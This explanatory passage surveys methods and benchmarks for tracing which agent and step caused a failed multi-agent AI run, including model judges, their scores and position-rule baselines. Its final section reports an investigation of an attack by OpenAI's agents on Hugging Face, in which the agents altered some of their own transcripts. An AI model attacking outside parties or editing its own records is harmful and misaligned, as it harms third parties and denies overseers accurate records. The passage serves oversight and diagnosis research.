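Li and colleagues saved annotation time on their coding runs by giving each annotator all the runs of a task, which came from 15 combinations of model and harness. The annotator had to learn the task and its solution only once, and could recognise the same mistake when another agent made it. A developer who runs a team five times on each task can do the same, although an annotator who has just seen one explanation for a failure may be too quick to apply it to the next run.

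Software can do some of the preparation. According to Huang and colleagues, researchers who study agent failures often build their own labelling tool and then abandon it. Their program, Annotrace, reads traces in six common formats and displays each run as a nested list of steps, so a worker agent's searches appear under the assignment that prompted them. Users can write any questions about the steps and make some appear only after a certain answer, such as a question about what went wrong that appears only if the annotator has marked a step as faulty.

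Annotrace also uses a language model to read ten runs and suggest up to three questions, each with four possible answers. The model can then draft answers for the annotator to correct. A draft takes three to five seconds per run and costs less than a cent per call. The program records whether each answer came from the model or a person, and a draft never replaces a person's answer.

Huang and colleagues have not shown how much time this saves. They report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 between two models, but on only 22 answers from six runs, and two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In another test, the program divided 40 runs into the same 235 units that people had earlier identified by hand, which shows that it can organise a trace correctly. The annotator still has to read the steps and open the web pages to know whether a draft is right.

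A language model's draft labels may also influence the people who correct them, especially when it is hard to tell which step was decisive. OSWorld-Pro avoided this by forbidding its annotators to use language models. A developer who wants to use drafts can check for this influence by having someone label a few runs without them and comparing the two sets of labels with Annotrace.

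## Using models to judge steps

Having an expert spend half an hour reading each failed run is too slow for a developer with hundreds of them. Researchers have therefore tried giving the trace to a model judge, as evaluators do with final answers, and asking it which agent and which step caused the failure. They count the judge's answer as correct if it matches the label human annotators agreed on.

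### Procedures and their reading cost

Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures. In the simplest, all-at-once, the judge reads the whole trace and identifies the agent that made the mistake and the step where it occurred. In the step-by-step procedure, the judge reads the trace one step at a time, decides whether each new step contains a mistake, and stops at the first one that does. In binary search, the judge reads the whole trace, decides which half contains the mistake, and repeats the process on that half until one step is left.

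If reading one step once counts as one reading, a trace of 64 steps requires:

| Procedure | Questions to the judge | Step readings |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 1 | 64 |
| Step-by-step | up to 64 | up to 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 |
| Binary search | 6 | 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 126 |

Zhang and colleagues measured token use on the logs of Magentic-One, the hand-designed team in their Who&When collection. All-at-once used 17,106 tokens, binary search 34,659 and step-by-step 87,720. Binary search used about twice as many tokens as all-at-once, as expected from the table. Step-by-step used only about five times as many as all-at-once, probably because the judge often reported a mistake long before the end of the log.

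A judge that stops at the first mistake it finds has less to read, but a false alarm can stop it before it reaches the real mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the real mistake is at step 20, its chance of getting that far is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. It also has to evaluate each step without seeing whether a later agent repairs the mistake. In the revenue run, it would have to evaluate searcher A's $30 million figure before reading what the checker did with it.

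Binary search needs six correct decisions in a row to find one bad step among 64. If each decision is right 80% of the time, the whole search succeeds only 26% of the time. After the first decision, the judge no longer sees the other half of the steps, which may contain the assignment or web page it needs. All-at-once avoids both problems, but the judge has to find one bad step in a very long text.

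### The first scores

In 2025, with GPT-4o as the judge, the best scores on Who&When were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. No single procedure achieved both:

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures give equal weight to Magentic-One and the software-generated teams, and to tests with and without the correct answer to the task. All-at-once found the step less often than random choice did.

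Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, partly because an agent usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. If the orchestrator asked for the wrong year at step 1, a judge that blames the orchestrator's addition at step 5 gets credit for naming the agent, but a developer who checks the addition will find nothing wrong.

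All three procedures did worst on long traces, finding almost none of the decisive steps in Magentic-One's logs of 93 to 130 steps. Across all Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once judge came within five steps of the labeled step 43.1% of the time. Even then, a developer would still have up to 11 steps to read.

Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the procedures. The judge first read the whole log to name an agent, then went through that agent's steps one at a time. Step accuracy on Magentic-One was 12.3%, up from 7.9% for step-by-step alone, but the method used 149,177 tokens, almost nine times as many as all-at-once.

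The judges were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three procedures, like the annotators, most often attributed failures to Magentic-One's web-browsing agent. A developer could use these counts to decide which agent to work on first, provided that the judge's mistakes aren't skewed towards one agent.

In TRAIL, the judge has to find every error in a trace and name its type. In May 2025, the best model Deshpande and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when both the type and the location had to be right. This score isn't directly comparable to the 14.2% on Who&When, where the judge names one step and no error type. Some of TRAIL's traces were too long for the models to read in full, and some of its labels are inconsistent.

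### What the judge can see

Part of the trouble in 2025 was that the Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it had read. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues tested judges on the 220 failures in TraceElephant, which records both. Their main judge was again GPT-4o, this time working as an agent. It could list the outputs of all the steps and open the full input and output of any step before submitting its judgment. It also had the correct answer to the task or, for coding tasks, the test results.

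| What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| No metadata (the agents' instructions and the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Without the inputs and metadata, the judge found the right step only slightly more than half as often. Its accuracy at identifying the right agent fell much less, probably because an agent's role is often clear from its output. When an all-at-once judge received only the outputs, it identified the right agent 51% of the time and the right step 16% of the time, close to the same model's results on Who&When. This suggests that the incomplete logs caused much of the poor performance in 2025.

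Replay, which let the judge test up to three suspected steps, added three points to the step score. The judge traced about seven more of the 220 failures to the right step, so chance could explain much of the gain. Without the correct answer, the judge's score with full traces fell to 26.1%. That lower score is more relevant to developers diagnosing failures in a live product, where the correct answer isn't available.

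The ranking of the procedures also changed. With full traces, all-at-once found the right step in 28.1% of failures, step-by-step in 16.7% and binary search in 12.9%. Chen and colleagues think the longer traces overloaded the step-by-step judge. That judge may also have done worse because it stops at the first mistake it finds, while the decisive step, as they define it, is often a later one where an agent missed that mistake.

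Mistakes made early in a run were especially hard to find. On Magentic-One's traces, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until the work based on it fails, and by then the trace contains many other possible causes.

TraceElephant also allows a rough comparison between teams and a single agent:

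| System | Failures | Right agent or module | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent, a team assembled for each task | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One, a fixed team | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent, a single coding agent | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

The single agent's traces were about as hard to judge as the teams', which is some evidence that teamwork is not the main reason the faulty step is hard to find. But the single agent repaired software while the teams answered research questions. The single agent also had only 44 failures, so the 95% confidence interval for its step score runs from about 16% to 43%, and a real difference of ten points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

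### Better procedures and better models

Scores on Who&When have risen a great deal since 2025. Liao and colleagues' method, which traces how errors spread and then picks at most four suspects, reached 32.8% step accuracy on Magentic-One and 50.0% on the generated teams. They still used GPT-4o, so a newer model can't explain the improvement. When the model chose its suspects without tracing the errors, the scores fell to 19.0% and 29.4%.

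*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on the points where one step uses information from another. In one of its examples, a program correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ends up in the final answer. A method that only traces where information came from would connect these steps without showing which one was wrong.

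The judge works in three stages. It first estimates which earlier steps each step depended on. It then classifies how each step used the information from at most two of those earlier steps. The agent may have used the information faithfully, misread it, accepted it without checking, passed on an existing error or repaired one. Finally, the judge reads the whole trace and these findings and names a step, which may be one the earlier stages didn't flag.

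Guo and colleagues used Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. They also gave Jev the plain all-at-once question, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure. The table gives step accuracy on Who&When when the judge doesn't know the correct answer to the task:

| Procedure | Model | Magentic-One (58 failures) | Generated teams (126 failures) |
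|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Error tracing, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| All-at-once, Guo and colleagues | Jev | 24.1% | 50.0% |
| Checking the use of information, Guo and colleagues | Jev | 31.0% | 54.0% |

Either a better procedure or a different model alone raised the score on the generated teams to 50%, and combining them added only four points. Who&When has been public since 2025, so a newer model may also have seen some of its labels in training.

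The top scores in this table are too close to rank reliably. On Magentic-One, 32.8% and 31.0% differ by a single failure. On the generated teams, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about nine points. Liao and colleagues present their 50.0% as a record, but their comparison leaves out RAFFLES, which repeatedly proposes and criticises explanations and had already scored 51.6%.

Combining four sets of failures gives Guo and colleagues stronger evidence that their extra checks help. Across those sets, adding the checks to the dependency map corrected 34 of the judge's answers and made five correct answers wrong.

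A newer model doesn't always do better. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three more recent open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7), their method scored between 24.6% and 29.3% on Magentic-One and about 40% on the generated teams. The method's instructions may suit GPT-4o best. They also contain rules about whom to blame, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that carried it out. Such rules can improve a judge's agreement with one group of annotators but not with another.

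Removing irrelevant steps before the judge reads the trace can also help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this raised GPT-5's accuracy by 17.9 points in identifying the agent at fault and 13.6 points in identifying the step. The best combination added the filter to an existing method called CORRECT and reached 72.3% accuracy for the agent and 50.0% for the step.

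Judges score higher on errors that researchers inserted. Guo and colleagues' method found 80.9% of the inserted errors in 811 Magentic-One runs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. But the all-at-once method already found 78.7%, and Guo and colleagues' method fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. Inserted errors may also stand out more than those an agent makes by itself.

The logs of such runs can reveal which message was altered. In 636 of the 811 runs, the orchestrator's record of its instructions matched every message except the altered one. A judge could have found the error by comparing the record with the messages, without understanding the task. Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing.

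A model trained to find mistakes can do much better than one that only receives instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on labelled failures and tested it on TracerTraj, a collection covering coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. Their model named the right agent in 81.0% of failures and the right step in 63.3%. With only instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 32.7% and Gemini-3.1-Flash in 23.3%. A trained model can learn patterns specific to one collection as well as the signs of a mistake, so its accuracy may be lower on a new kind of agent team.

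None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026, so they may understate how well a model can now judge steps. The cost of having a model read runs of this size is already a minor obstacle. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 failures they tested, or less than a fifth of a cent each.

### A rule that reads nothing

In October 2026, Naagarajan and Streif showed that a high step score may require no judgement. They tested a rule that always names the last step on three sets of failures by single agents in simulated customer service. The rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and a GPT-4o judge that read the runs did worse on all three sets.

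The rule succeeds because most of these agents failed by giving up, usually at or near the end of the run, and the label marks that point. Also, in the set where the rule scored 88%, 14 of the 34 failures had only one step, so any rule would have picked the right one.

On the 38 failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the best simple rule based on a step's position scored 44.2%. Choosing a step at random would have scored 42.5%, which is high only because the runs are so short.

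Judges can also lose points by using a different definition of "decisive" from the one behind the labels. On longer runs, the GPT-4o judge often chose one of the first two steps, apparently looking for the origin of the problem. Naagarajan and Streif tested this explanation with another model, Mistral-Small-24B. It scored 41% on one set of runs, then 85% on the same runs after they told it that the label for an abandoned task marks the point of giving up. The last-step rule still did slightly better, at 88%.

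They propose reporting how far a judge improves on position alone:

positional lift = judge's accuracy − accuracy of the best position rule

Each position rule always names the first, the middle or the last step. To avoid choosing a rule that fits the data only by chance, the evaluator picks the best rule on a random half of the runs, scores it on the other half, and repeats this with many splits. A judge gets credit only if its lift is clearly above zero after allowing for chance and for the number of methods tested. In the example above, Mistral's 85% becomes a lift of −3 points.

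The correction makes less difference on Who&When, where the labels are more spread out. Always naming the last step scores 12.1% on Magentic-One, and always naming the first scores 15.9% on the generated teams. Naagarajan and Streif applied these baselines to published results. The table gives each method's step accuracy, with its lift in points in brackets:

| Method | Generated teams | Magentic-One |
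|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6% (+35.7) | 27.6% (+15.5) |
| AgenTracer-8B, without the correct answer | 37.3% (+21.4) | 20.7% (+8.6, not clear) |
| CORRECT | 38.1% (+22.2) | 17.2% (+5.1, not clear) |
| CHIEF | not included | 29.3% (+17.2) |
| Best procedure from 2025 | 25.4% (+9.5, not clear) | 8.6% (−3.4) |

AgenTracer-8B is a small model trained to find faulty steps, and CHIEF organises the trace as a graph of causes. Of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif checked on both halves of the collection, only RAFFLES has a clear advantage on each. They checked CHIEF only on Magentic-One, but Liao and colleagues report that it scores 45.6% on the generated teams, far above the 15.9% from always naming the first step.

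Always naming the second step is a stronger position rule. It is right for 26.0% of the generated teams' failures, slightly more than the best procedure from 2025. RAFFLES, AgenTracer-8B and CORRECT still score higher than this rule. Naagarajan and Streif didn't test the two methods from October 2026, but those methods' scores are 28 points (Guo and colleagues) and 24 points (Liao and colleagues) higher than the rule's.

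The criticism therefore shows that a step score means little without a baseline for the same data, not that model judges are useless. TraceElephant needs a baseline too, because the decisive steps for Magentic-One and SWE-Agent are concentrated early in the run. Chen and colleagues compared five judging methods but didn't include a position rule. Jiang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include one either, so it is unclear how much of their 63.3% depends on the positions of the labels.

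### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Benchmarks supply short traces and labels to check against, but a real investigation may have neither. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, each covering one agent's run. Even at half an hour per transcript, one person would have needed 650 hours to read them.

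The researchers used models for much of the analysis, though they describe these models as "often-unreliable AI agents". The work used roughly $400,000 in model credits, or about $300 per transcript, though the credits also paid for experiments. The models' labels were not always precise enough to use. One automated classifier confused two categories of message so often that the researchers merged them in a chart.

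The agents had made small, localized changes to about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. All the judging procedures described here rely on the trace being an accurate record of what each agent did. If an agent has changed its own record, a judge may clear the agent that made the mistake and blame one that acted correctly.

Even an accurate record may be incomplete, because the reasoning that a model writes down doesn't always show how it reached its answer.
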